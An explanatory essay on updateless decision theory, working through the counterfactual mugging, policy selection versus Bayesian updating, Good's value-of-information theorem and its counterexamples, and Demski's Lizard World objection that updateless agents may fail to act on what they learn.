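# Updateless policies and learning from experience

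## How an updateless agent chooses

On most accounts of rational choice, an agent revises its beliefs whenever it learns something, then picks the act that looks best given the revised beliefs. An updateless agent instead uses the beliefs it held before the evidence came in to work out which plan for responding to evidence would do best, and it follows that plan even when the evidence makes another act look better. The idea took its present form on an internet forum in 2009 and belongs to decision theory, the field between philosophy and mathematics that studies how an agent with certain beliefs and aims ought to choose.

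A walker thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of rain. This is her prior, the probability she assigns before seeing a given piece of evidence. She then sees that her barometer has fallen, which it does before 80 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on evidence, raises her probability of rain to about 63 per cent, which is her posterior. Her utility is a number for how much she likes each outcome (soaked, dry, or dry but carrying an umbrella), and the expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. With two possible readings and two acts, she has four policies, including "take the umbrella if the barometer has fallen, otherwise leave it" and "always take it".

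An updateful agent chooses one act at a time. On seeing an observation o, it takes the act a that maximises

E[u | o, a],

the expected utility of doing a, calculated from the posterior, with o already accepted as true. An updateless agent chooses the whole policy first. Write w for a world (everything about how things might be, apart from what the agent decides), P(w) for its prior probability, π for a policy, and u(w, π) for the utility that results if w is the real world and the agent follows π. The agent finds the policy that maximises

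Σ_w P(w) · u(w, π),

and then, on seeing o, it does π(o), the act which that policy assigns to o. The observation still matters, because it tells the agent which line of the plan to carry out. It never changes the weights P(w). McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets the procedure out as an algorithm whose main calculation depends on no input at all. Once the agent has found the best mapping from inputs to outputs and remembers it, it never needs to calculate an expected utility again.

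The two rules lead to the same choice for the walker, so an updateless walker will take her umbrella when the barometer falls. They lead to different choices when a payoff in one possible course of events depends on what the agent would do in another.

### The counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov (2009) introduced a problem still used to distinguish the two rules in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Omega, a predictor whom the agent knows to be reliable and honest, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. Omega can predict this without asking. The coin has now landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money.

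A branch is any way things could turn out according to the prior, including one that the agent later learns did not happen. Here the payoff in the heads branch depends on the agent's act in the tails branch, so the problem involves cross-branch dependence. If utility is money, the possible policies score as follows.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
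| Pay on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The $4,950 comes from 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100. An updateless agent chooses by the fourth column, so it pays. An updateful agent that has seen tails assigns zero probability to heads, so it chooses by the last column and refuses. Omega can predict this refusal, so it would have given the agent nothing if the coin had landed heads.

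Paying can have the higher expected value even if Omega is sometimes wrong. If Omega predicts correctly with probability r, whether the agent is disposed to pay or to refuse, then before the toss the expected value of paying exceeds that of refusing by 5,000 × (2r − 1) − 50 dollars, which is positive when r is above 50.5 per cent.

An updateful agent who hears of the game before the toss agrees with the updateless agent that it should pay on tails. Nesov describes a contract it could make, under which a third party takes $1,000 from it if Omega asks for the $100 and it doesn't pay. The updateful agent then pays on tails, because losing $100 is better than losing $1,000. Without the contract it abandons its plan, so it lacks dynamic consistency, which means later carrying out the plan one earlier judged best. In Nesov's story the agent can't sign a contract, because it first hears of the game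 after the coin has landed. An updateless agent doesn't need one, because it acts as it would earlier have wanted to commit itself to act, whether or not it had the chance to commit.

Nesov's readers disagreed from the start. One commenter objected that the coin had already landed on the losing side, that the game would not repeat, and that handing over $100 could not raise anybody's chance of getting $10,000. Another asked him to imagine that the coin had landed the other way and that Omega had come to apologize, explaining that it would have paid him $10,000 if its simulation of him had not refused to pay. He would then certainly wish to be the sort of person who pays. Each commenter describes one branch correctly, but they disagree about how much a branch should count once the agent knows it did not happen. An updateful agent gives that branch no weight, while an updateless agent gives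 both branches the same equal weight they had at the start. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), a later post on the forum, explains this case by saying that learning the coin landed tails affects nothing.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a game that it treats as equivalent to the counterfactual mugging, but that needs no uncanny predictor. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's own penalties make it best for him to state what he really believes, and he reasons well about Alice. If she draws a low card and shows it, p falls to 0 and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob concludes that any card she hides is high, and she loses a full dollar. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card,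 p stays at one half and she loses 25 cents whichever card she has. Before the deal, she therefore prefers never to show it, but if she is updateful, she will show a low card once she has drawn it. An updateless Alice accepts the 25-cent loss on a low card because hiding it lets her keep a high card secret.

In a blackmail problem, the agent's policy can determine whether the observation it responds to ever occurs. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an automated trader and a researcher who has read its source code and can predict it perfectly. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the trader wires the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher will release it only if confident that the trader will pay. A trader that decides after seeing the virus pays, because losing $100 million is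 better than losing at least $150 million. A trader that compares policies chooses to refuse and loses nothing, because the researcher releases the virus if the trader's policy is to pay, but not if its policy is to refuse.

### Where the rule came from

Nesov's post is dated 19 March 2009. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* followed on 13 August, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai (2009) wanted to combine ideas then circulating on LessWrong into a theory less prone to paradox than existing ones. Nesov's problem is now mostly used to illustrate that theory, which was later named "updateless decision theory", or UDT.

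Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S, which receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return a string Y. If S returns Y on input X, then every program that runs S, or a logically equivalent algorithm, on X receives Y. Dai treats the physical universe as one such program. Because S may not know which universe it is in, it considers many candidate programs and picks the output with the best expected result across all the ones it cares about. It never conditions on X. S can ignore candidates that never give it X and are logically independent of its answer, without setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest.

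Dai's first worked example is the counterfactual mugging, written as a few lines of code, with the sides of the coin swapped and $100 already in the agent's account. An agent that pays ends up with $5,050 on average and one that refuses ends up with $100, so the gap is again $4,950. The choice depends heavily on the prediction, because the algorithm has to examine Omega's prediction routine and judge whether choosing to pay makes a forecast of paying sufficiently more likely.

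Dai acknowledged that no one knew how an agent should handle uncertainty about mathematics, including uncertainty about what its own code will output, so he gave the algorithm a "mathematical intuition subroutine" as a stand-in. He also left open how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. The mugging was not his only concern. *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (Dai, 2012) starts with Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about what someone should believe about a coin toss when she wakes without knowing whether she has woken before. It then lists several other problems about agents who are unsure of their place in the world.

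The rule at the top of this section ranges over policies because of a flaw in the first version of the theory, which looked for the best output for the particular input the agent had received. Suppose an agent and its copy are numbered 1 and 2, and each wins $10 if they choose different letters, A or B, without communicating. If each considers only what its own number should answer, neither has a way to break the tie between A and B, because both are reasoning in the same way. An agent that compares whole policies finds "A if I am 1, B if I am 2", and both copies win as long as they break ties between equally good policies the same way. Dai made this change in February 2010, and Rice's timeline lists the result as UDT1.1.

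The idea of choosing by policy predates the forum. Soares and Fallenstein trace it to the philosopher David Gauthier in 1994 and to a 2004 paper by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, and they note that in 2010 Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Dai's. They distinguish choosing by policy from Dai's second idea, that an agent should reason as though it settles the output of every instance of its algorithm at once.

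*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) makes a related separation formally. Decision theorists have long disputed whether to rank acts by what they bring about, as causal decision theory does, or by how good the news of having done them would be, as evidential decision theory does. The paper's formulas for the two theories differ in how they treat the act, but both condition on what the agent has observed. In its formula for functional decision theory, the agent evaluates a decision rule instead of an act and does not condition on the observation. The paper uses "updatelessness" to mean only this lack of conditioning.

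Their test case is a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. One box holds $1,000, and the other holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent, on seeing the million, to leave the $1,000 behind. An agent that decides after seeing the million will take both boxes, whether it reasons causally or evidentially, because the money is already there. An agent that does not condition on seeing the million will take only the million. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, a policy of leaving the $1,000 has an expected value of about $990,000, and a policy of always taking both boxes has one of about $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an updateless version of causal decision theory would also take only the million, so the result does not depend on functional decision theory's unusual notion of causation. One can therefore accept or reject updatelessness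 without settling the older dispute between causal and evidential decision theory.

### What the prior has to bear

Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing by policy can only help. An agent that selects policies can always select the policy of conditioning on everything it sees, but an agent that conditions on everything it sees cannot always imitate the best policy. They conclude that whenever the two approaches differ, the policy-selecting agent does better. That is right if performance means the average payoff over the prior. But in the mugging, after tails, the agent who paid is $100 poorer than the agent who refused, and nothing that happens later makes up the difference. The claim that the paying agent did better depends on giving a weight of one half to heads, which did not occur.

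The choice does not depend much on the exact prior probability of heads. If that probability is q, paying has an expected value of 10,000q − 100(1 − q) dollars, so an updateless agent pays whenever q is above roughly 1 per cent. The source of the prior is more troubling. In a postscript, Nesov supposes that the coin is deterministic and was practically always going to land tails, so Omega was never going to consider paying out the $10,000. An agent that did not know this when it formed its prior, and gave each side one half, will still pay. Even if it later learns exactly how the coin works, it continues to use its prior probabilities when it chooses.

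Demski and Garrabrant add that UDT only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. They doubt that a realistic agent can have a prior that covers them all, since it is smaller than the world it lives in and has to think of new possibilities as it goes along.

Evidence may correct an updateful agent's bad prior, because the agent replaces its old probabilities with a posterior each time it updates. An updateless agent keeps judging its policies by the same prior, whatever that prior is and whenever the agent fixes it, so it can't rely on updating to correct a bad one.

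## When a policy fixed in advance still learns from evidence

An updateless agent still responds to evidence. The walker with the barometer never revises her 30 per cent, yet she carries an umbrella on exactly the days when an updateful walker would. Most everyday problems are like hers in having no cross-branch dependence. In such problems, an updateless agent and an updateful agent with the same prior do the same thing after every observation, so if a run of evidence makes one change course, the other does too at the same moment.

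### Why the two rules usually agree

The updateless agent maximises Σ_w P(w) · u(w, π). Write o(w) for the observation it makes in world w, and suppose that its payoff in each world depends only on which world it is in and which act it performs there. Then u(w, π) is just v(w, π(o(w))), where v(w, a) is the payoff from doing a in w. Each world comes with exactly one observation, so we can sort the worlds into groups by observation and add up one group at a time:

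Σ_w P(w) · v(w, π(o(w))) = Σ_o Σ_{w in group o} P(w) · v(w, π(o)).

For a world in group o, the definition of conditional probability gives P(w) = P(o) · P(w | o). Substituting this turns the right-hand side into

Σ_o P(o) · E[v | o, π(o)].

The posterior P(w | o) appears in this calculation even though the weights never changed. Each term of the final sum contains only one entry of the policy, the act π(o). The agent can choose each entry independently, so it maximises the total by maximising each term separately. P(o) is a positive constant, so it doesn't affect which act is best. The best entry for o is therefore the act that maximises E[v | o, a], which is the act the updateful rule selects.

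The two agents can still choose differently when two acts are exactly tied. The derivation also doesn't determine what to do after an observation that the prior gave zero probability, because that observation's term is zero whatever the agent does. Otherwise the result is general, so o can stand for a long history of observations, and the policy can include instructions for learning over a lifetime.

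### A test and two treatments

A doctor has a patient who needs either treatment A or treatment B. Each is equally likely to be the right one. The right treatment is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing. A free test points to the right treatment 80 per cent of the time, whichever treatment that is.

| Policy | Value if A is right | Value if B is right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the test | 80 | 80 | 80 |
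| Always give A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Always give B | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Do the opposite of the test | 20 | 20 | 20 |

An updateless doctor compares the figures in the last column and chooses to follow the test. An updateful doctor waits for the result. If it points to A, her probability that A is right rises to 80 per cent, so giving A is worth 80 and giving B is worth 20, and she gives A. By the same reasoning, she gives B if the result points to B, so she follows the test too. Each result has a probability of one half and contributes 40 to the total of 80, as in the derivation.

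Both doctors will also ignore the test in the same circumstances. Suppose A is 90 per cent likely to be right at first. One result pointing to B lowers that only to 69 per cent, so both doctors still give A. If a second, independent test also points to B, the probability falls to 36 per cent and both switch to B. The updateless doctor chose the policy "give A unless both tests point to B" at the start, because that policy is worth 92.8, compared with 90 for always giving A.

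A fixed policy can correct a mistaken opinion about the test. Suppose the doctor sees many patients and learns after each one which treatment was right. Before the first patient, she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the laboratory has swapped its labels, which would make the test right only 20 per cent of the time. Each wrong result is four times as likely if the labels are swapped, and each right result is four times as likely if they are not. When wrong results outnumber right ones by three, the odds of a swap are 64 to 99, and an updateful doctor still follows the test. When the difference reaches four, the odds are 256 to 99, and she starts doing the opposite. An updateless doctor switches at the same point, because her policy already contains that instruction. If either doctor had started by giving the swap a probability of zero, she would have followed the test forever.

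### The term that stops the sum from splitting

Suppose that Omega pays the doctor a bonus of 70 whenever the test points to A, provided that she would have given A if it had pointed to B. The two treatments are again equally likely to be right. Following the test is still worth 80, but always giving A is now worth 50 plus half of 70, which is 85. An updateless doctor therefore gives A even when the test points to B, although her patient then has only a 20 per cent chance of getting the right treatment. An updateful doctor who sees the test point to B gives B, because the bonus is paid only when the test points to A.

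The payoff in the worlds where the test points to A now contains π(B), the entry for a different observation. In general, the sum stops splitting when u(w, π) depends on π(o′) for some o′ that the agent does not observe in w. In the counterfactual mugging, let x be 1 if the policy is to pay on tails and 0 if it is to refuse. The prior expected value is

½ · 10,000x + ½ · (−100x).

The first term belongs to the heads branch, but x is the agent's choice on tails. Conditioning on tails removes the first term.

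Before the test, a policy of giving A on a B result lowers the doctor's expected payoff by half of 80 − 20, or 30, and raises it by half of Omega's bonus. If the bonus were 50, it would add only 25, so she would follow the test despite Omega. An agent that faces one counterfactual mugging and a thousand ordinary patients can still treat each patient as an updateful doctor would, as long as its payoffs add up and no predictor's payment depends on how it treats them.

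MacDermott and colleagues' causal diagrams show where the extra term comes from. They give the agent's decision rule its own node, with an arrow to its act. In Newcomb problems, another arrow runs from the decision rule to the mechanism behind the prediction, and so to the payoff. An agent that conditions on the contents of a transparent box blocks this second route and counts only the effects of its act. The doctor's problem without Omega has no second route. In the transparent-box problem, the policy also affects how often the agent sees the million, so the weight P(o), which is constant in the derivation, varies with π.

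### Good's theorem and what it assumes

An updateful agent might still seem to have the better claim to learning from evidence because of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Under the theorem, an agent that can either choose now or make a free observation first should expect to do at least as well by observing first. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should bother to make new observations. Others had reached the result earlier. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits Leonard Savage with a proof in 1954. Graves extended the theorem to evidence that shifts an agent's probabilities without making anything certain.

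The proof is short. Let e stand for a possible result of the observation. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act for every e, so it gets

max_a Σ_e P(e) · E[v | e, a].

An agent that observes first can pick a different act for each e, so it gets

Σ_e P(e) · max_a E[v | e, a].

An average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages. The difference is the value of information, the gain in expected utility from being able to act on the evidence. For the doctor it is 80 − 50 = 30. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare an agent who can act on evidence to a government that can set a separate tax regime for each state instead of one for the whole country. By its own measure, the government can't do worse, since it can still set the same regime everywhere.

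The theorem assumes that nothing reacts to the agent becoming informed. In Ahmed and Salow's version, making the observation must not affect any event on which the success of an act depends. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list further conditions, including dynamic consistency. They credit the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that welfare can fall when people respond to someone else's acquiring information.

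The card game described earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose Bob can tell whether Alice has looked at her card. If she doesn't look, she keeps it hidden and loses 25 cents. If she looks and is updateful, she loses 50 cents on average, so she would pay up to 25 cents not to look. An updateless Alice loses nothing extra by looking, because she will hide the card whatever it is.

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives two cases with predictors. In one, called Rain, an agent may take a black box or a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining, which has no bearing on what the boxes contain. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one if she expected the agent to look, or $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one if she expected it not to. The agent thinks the two forecasts equally likely. If it reasons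 causally and doesn't look, it takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it looks, it becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this and takes the black box, which was worth 50 cents by its earlier probabilities, so it is better off not looking.

His other case is Newcomb's problem with an offer to look inside the opaque box before choosing. The predictor has taken the agent's response to the offer into account. An agent that reasons evidentially will take both boxes once it has looked, whatever it sees, so the predictor will probably have left the opaque box empty. The agent should therefore decline the offer. Schwarz uses the case to find the proof's faulty step, which weights each possible result of looking by its probability before the agent has decided whether to look. If the agent is convinced that it will decline to look and will leave the $1,000, it is almost certain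 that the million is there, and the formula values looking at nearly $1,001,000. That figure is clearly wrong, because the million would probably not be there if the agent were going to look. The step is valid only if the probabilities of the results are the same whether or not the agent looks. The philosopher Brian Skyrms argued in 1990 that a careful choice of states repairs the proof, but Schwarz thinks the counterexamples also undermine that argument.

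In the Newcomb version, an updateless agent can accept the offer, look inside, still leave the $1,000, and earn as much as if it had never looked. In Rain, if the predictor is reliable, the agent can get at most $1 by looking and $2 by not looking, so it doesn't look. The cases differ because the Newcomb predictor responds to what the agent would do after looking, which a policy can settle in advance, while the predictor in Rain responds to the looking itself, which no policy for using the information can undo.

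### Choosing how an act depends on a fact

Ahmed and Salow replace Good's advice to look before acting with a weaker principle they call Conditionality, that you should make your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so for free. The agent chooses among all the ways its act could depend on the answer. These extra options can't make it worse off, because it can still choose any of its original acts by doing the same thing whatever the answer is. The agent never has to learn the answer. For example, a gambler could program a computer to place a bet that depends on a fact about a coin that she herself will never learn. Choosing a policy is much like choosing how an act depends on the answer. Good's theorem follows from Conditionality whenever looking and then deciding amounts to choosing the best form of dependence in advance.

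Ahmed and Salow give two examples, neither involving a predictor, in which the best policy fixed in advance differs from doing what seems best after seeing the evidence. In the first, an agent can glance at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. A glance can only place the hand to within one position on either side, so if it points to 52, she can't rule out 51 or 53. For 60 cents each, she can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd and another that pays $1 if it is even. Two of the three positions she considers possible are odd, so she gives odd a probability of two thirds, buys that bet and loses. At every position the glance leads her to buy the losing bet, so she is certain to lose 60 cents if she looks and then does what seems best. If she had a policy of buying neither bet, whatever she saw, she would lose nothing. The derivation above doesn't cover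 this case because it sorted worlds into groups that don't overlap, and the ranges she might see do overlap. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that some philosophers dispute this account of what she learns from the glance.

In the second example the difficulty comes from the agent's tastes. Someone will draw a number from 1 to 100. Many people would rather get $5 million if the number is between 2 and 11 than $1 million if it is between 1 and 11. But when they would also get $1 million on every number from 12 to 100, the same people prefer the certain million. Suppose they can first find out whether the number is above 11. If it isn't, the two choices become identical, so they can't keep both preferences, and in at least one of the choices they would rather not know. These preferences violate expected utility theory, and Ahmed and Salow claim only that they aren't obviously irrational. People who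 have them care how the prizes are spread across branches, so the value they attach to a branch depends on what they would have received in the others.

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) deals with agents that hold a set of probability distributions and rank acts by their lowest expected value across that set. Free information can't lower the value guaranteed to such an agent if it can choose a policy of ignoring the signal, but it can leave the agent worse off if the agent has to act on the signal.

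### Yudkowsky and Soto on learning

In 2024 Martín Soto, who had worked on decision theory with Demski, published an essay on LessWrong arguing that updatelessness leaves open most of the problems it was meant to solve. He described updateless agents as scared to learn more than their prior contains. LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, replied that he didn't recognise updatelessness in that description. To him, learning means reacting to new information as one's past self would have wanted in that branch. An agent that does this has no reason to stay ignorant, unless someone goes out of their way, and accepts a loss, to punish it for learning.

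The exception covers cases like Rain, although Schwarz leaves open whether his predictor gains or loses by it. Other exceptions are harmless and involve no adversary. In another of Schwarz's examples, a reader would rather not find out who the villain of a crime novel is before reading it. An updateless reader has the same reason to avoid the plot summary.

Soto agreed with Yudkowsky. He said he had drawn a caricature for lay readers, and that an updateless agent may well decide to make a later act depend on a later fact. He restated the trade-off as whether to allow that dependence, and in what form. An agent whose acts depend on more facts can respond well to more situations, but others who foresee its responses may exploit them. The automated trader in the blackmail problem benefits from letting its investments depend on the news, but not from letting a payment depend on the virus.

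An agent can choose separately for each act whether to let it depend on a piece of evidence. Suppose that after the coin in the counterfactual mugging has landed tails, a bystander offers a dollar to anyone who can name the side that came up. An updateless agent says "tails", takes the dollar, and then hands Omega $100. It uses its knowledge of how the coin landed to answer the bystander, but not to decide whether to pay Omega.

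This leaves open how an agent should choose which dependencies to allow. Soto answered that no rule can settle this independently of the agent's beliefs. Different priors recommend different dependencies, and the agent has to choose among them before it has the information that would show which choice was right. He granted that anyone who simply wants the highest expected value under a given prior should be updateless, but he still objected that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because the prior might be bad.

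### Two ways of ending up poorer

An updateless agent may end up poorer than an updateful one because it knowingly accepted a loss in one branch in exchange for a gain in another. Examples are the $100 it hands over on tails and the doctor's poor treatment of patients whose test points to B. The agent accounts for such losses from the start, and a perfectly accurate prior would not remove them.

An agent can also lose because its prior was mistaken. Suppose a swindler pretends to be Omega, always claims that the coin landed tails, asks for $100, and never pays anybody. An updateless agent that gives probability h to his being the real Omega values paying at 4,950h − 100(1 − h) dollars, so it pays if h is above about 2 per cent. If there is no real Omega, it loses $100 under a policy that could never have won it anything. The agent can't detect the error from its calculation, because the calculation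 uses the mistaken probability.

Evidence can still protect an updateless agent from some losses of this kind. If there is an accurate public list of known swindlers, the agent's best policy is to check the list and pay only people who aren't on it. The real Omega isn't on the list, so refusing to pay listed swindlers doesn't reduce what the agent receives on heads. An updateful agent can also lose because of a mistaken prior, like the doctor who gave the swapped labels a probability of zero. The updateless agent has a special difficulty when evidence shows that the other branch was never a real possibility, but its payoff in that branch depends on ignoring that evidence.

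Nesov's deterministic coin, which was practically certain to land tails, is hard to classify for this reason. If the right starting point is the agent's original ignorance, the $100 was worth paying for an even chance of $10,000. If it is the physics of the coin, heads had practically no chance and the agent paid $100 for nothing.

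## Hypotheses that evidence cannot remove

The result that updateless and updateful agents agree assumes that there is no cross-branch dependence in any world with nonzero prior probability, including worlds the agent later rules out. An agent that starts out knowing little needs a prior that covers many worlds, because it can never learn that it lives in a world to which it gave no probability. Abram Demski's LessWrong post *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (August 2024) argues that a prior this broad will also include strange worlds where payoffs depend on what the agent would do elsewhere. An updateless agent will keep making sacrifices for such a world even after learning that the world isn't real.

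Demski observes that when people apply UDT to a thought experiment, they treat the probabilities in the story, with its fair coin and reliable Omega, as the agent's entire prior. That would make sense if the agent had come into existence just before Omega appeared. A more realistic agent has lived for some time and gathered enough evidence to be confident that it now faces a counterfactual mugging. It will pay only if nothing else in its original prior weighs against paying, and Demski doubts that a broad prior meets this condition.

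### Lizard World

In his example, the agent's prior gives it a 50 per cent chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they richly reward anyone whose policy matches what an updateful agent would do. They have to make an exception for their own reward, which is itself a counterfactual mugging because what the agent receives in Lizard World depends on what it would do on Earth.

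Demski doesn't say how large the reward is. Suppose it is B dollars, the prior probability of Lizard World is q, and Omega offers the usual game on Earth.

| Policy for Earth | Average payoff on Earth | Payoff in Lizard World | Expected value under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $4,950 | $0 | 4,950(1 − q) |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | B | qB |

The agent refuses when qB > (1 − q) × 4,950. If q is Demski's 50 per cent, the reward B must exceed $4,950. If q is 1 per cent, B must exceed $490,050, and if q is one in a million, B must be nearly $5 billion. When the condition holds, the updateless agent refuses Omega, as an updateful agent does without considering lizards, so the two act alike in the problem that people use to show how they differ.

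Suppose the agent looks around and sees people, whereas in Lizard World it would have seen lizards at once. Its posterior probability for Lizard World falls to zero, but the inequality doesn't change, because q is the prior probability and B is a payoff in a world the agent has already ruled out. The agent could search the whole galaxy for lizards, find none, and win a bet that there are none, and it would still refuse Omega because of Lizard World.

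### Ignoring a useful test

The same thing can happen in a problem that has no Omega in it. Go back to the doctor, who loses 30 by ignoring her test, and suppose that the lizards reward anyone who would ignore it on Earth. An updateless doctor ignores the test when

B > 30(1 − q)/q,

which is 2,970 if q is 1 per cent. Half of her patients then get the wrong treatment, instead of one in five. Nothing on Earth depends on what she would do in some other branch, and she has no doubts about the test.

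A long career protects her if the imaginary reward is a single payment. Over 1,000 patients, ignoring the test costs 30,000, so the lizards would have to offer more than 2,970,000 to make it worthwhile. But if they pay separately for each patient, 2,970 per patient is again enough. The derivation that made the two doctors agree is still correct, but its assumption fails because her prior contains one world where the payoff depends on an entry of her policy that she never uses in that world.

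LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a topic page that Demski last edited in May 2026, puts the complaint more mildly, saying that UDT works well in well-defined problems that have high probability in the prior, but "in some senses, does not learn". The qualification "in some senses" is fair, because the doctor does learn. Her beliefs about the patient and the lizards change correctly, but what she has learned doesn't change the treatment she gives.

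### Whether the strange worlds cancel out

One of Demski's readers replied that a broad prior that includes the lizards would also include worlds that reward the opposite behaviour, and that an updateless agent would respond only to the difference between them. Suppose the prior gives 1 per cent to lizards who pay $1 million for refusing Omega, and 0.9 per cent to rival creatures who pay $1 million for paying him. Together, these creatures add $1,000 to the expected value of refusing. Paying Omega on Earth is worth 98.1 per cent of $4,950, or about $4,856, so the agent pays.

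Demski conceded that he had overstated the claim that such an agent would probably not learn, but he didn't expect everything to cancel. He now claimed that, unless someone designs the prior to avoid the problem, there will probably be many situations where worlds that look delusional to us influence the agent more than what it knows about its own branch. The example shows why near-cancellation may not be enough. If both kinds of creature pay $10 million, the lizards' advantage is worth $10,000 and the agent refuses. Neither Demski nor his reader calculated how closely the weights would balance in any actual broad prior, so the exchange doesn't settle their dispute over how often the problem arises.

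Another commenter on the same essay proposed ignoring lizards to save computing power. Many worlds are more probable than Lizard World and take less computation to consider, so an agent with limited resources should focus on those. Lizards with similar limits would probably never consider our world. If they had vastly more computing power, we couldn't work out what they wanted, and they would gain nothing by trying to influence us.

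The last step assumes the lizards hope to gain something, whereas Demski's lizards simply like updateful behaviour. The rest is sensible advice for an agent that can't examine everything, but such an agent avoids the problem by ignoring Lizard World, which has the same effect as giving it a prior probability of zero. The reader conceded that far-fetched hypotheses might deserve attention if someone could build a machine that considers every computable universe.

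### One coin toss, every week

Demski's essay opens with a case that doesn't involve a strange prior. Omega explains the counterfactual mugging, the coin has landed tails, and the agent pays $100. A week later Omega asks for another $100 and explains that it is using the same coin toss. In the third week it says it will keep coming forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have simulated the tails branch and paid the agent $10,000 each week that the simulated agent paid.

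Let d be a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies the value of money for each week it has to wait. Demski assumes some discounting of this sort, and otherwise values each dollar equally. Paying every week then has a prior expected value of

4,950 × (1 + d + d² + …) = 4,950/(1 − d).

Each week adds a positive term to the total, so skipping any week lowers it. The agent therefore pays every week. After 100 payments it has paid $10,000 and received nothing, and it has known since the first week that it would never receive anything.

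The result would be very different if Omega tossed a new coin every week. An agent that always paid when asked would then lose money over 100 weeks only if every toss landed tails, because one payment of $10,000 more than covers 99 payments of $100. The probability of 100 tails in a row is less than one in 10^30. The agent would also see Omega pay in about half the weeks. With a single toss, the agent has an even chance of losing $10,000 over the 100 weeks, and if the coin lands tails, the agent never sees Omega pay anybody.

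Demski expected readers to feel foolish about paying by around the hundredth week. For those who didn't, he suggested replacing the coin with a binary digit of π. An agent that hasn't yet calculated the digit may reasonably give 0 and 1 equal odds, but only one of them is mathematically possible. An updateless agent that keeps this prior pays every week for the sake of a world that couldn't have existed.

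Several readers didn't feel foolish. One pointed out that the repeated game resembles a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Another was content to keep paying for fifty years, which at $100 a week comes to $260,000, against $26 million if the coin had landed heads. That reader worried mainly about trusting someone who hadn't mentioned the later visits, and compared paying Omega to paying a lost bet that nobody can enforce, since a bettor also agrees to lose in one outcome in exchange for winning in another. A third would pay every time for the coin but leaned towards never paying for the digit of π, because a universe with a different digit would be inconsistent.

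Demski admitted that the example only conveys the intuition to people who already have it, and he thought Lizard World was more persuasive. He was right to rely more on Lizard World. In the first example, the agent learns nothing relevant between the first week and the hundredth, so anyone who thinks it should stop paying later needs a reason that didn't apply at the start. Demski looks for one in criteria that require an agent to accept the facts eventually, and in the idea of a bargain between the two branches that covers only some of the payments. Someone who accepts neither can consistently pay for ever. The same position is harder to accept in Lizard World, because the agent there may give up something valuable on Earth for a world that few people would want to include in their prior.

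He also found the version with π less compelling for digits near the beginning than for digits very far along, where paying seems reasonable. The updateless calculation is the same for both if the prior gives each an even chance. His reaction makes sense if the prior should already include whatever the agent could easily have worked out, but then the answer depends on the choice of prior.

### Heaven, hell and lizards

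One commenter asked why this should count against UDT in particular. An updateful agent that thinks it quite likely that God rewards people after death for not eating apples, and otherwise never intervenes, would avoid apples all its life. The commenter suggested that a reasonable prior would give such a god very little probability, and that the same solution should work for lizards.

Demski called this the heaven/hell problem and agreed that it was important. He replied that an updateless agent has this problem as well as the lizard problem, and that the lizard problem is harder to treat. An updateful agent has these defences against far-fetched heavens:

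- Every hypothesis gives a probability to each thing the agent might observe, called a likelihood, so evidence can raise or lower the hypothesis.
- A simplicity prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, should either supply sensible likelihoods or penalise an elaborate heaven from the outset.
- A person can correct the agent's estimates of how good various acts are.

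He thought none of them helped an updateless agent with Lizard World. Only the prior probability of Lizard World affects the choice, a simplicity prior isn't especially likely to rule it out, and correcting the agent's estimates doesn't lower that probability.

**Likelihoods.** This defence is weaker for the updateful agent than Demski's list suggests. If a god never intervenes, everything the agent sees is equally probable whether or not he exists. The agent's probability that he exists therefore never changes, and it avoids apples for life, just as an updateless agent would. Suppose the hypothesis also predicts a comet on a particular date, and no comet appears. The updateful agent rejects the hypothesis and eats an apple. The updateless agent normally eats one too, because the comet does appear in the god's world, so a rule for what to do if it doesn't appear has no effect on the agent's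 reward there.

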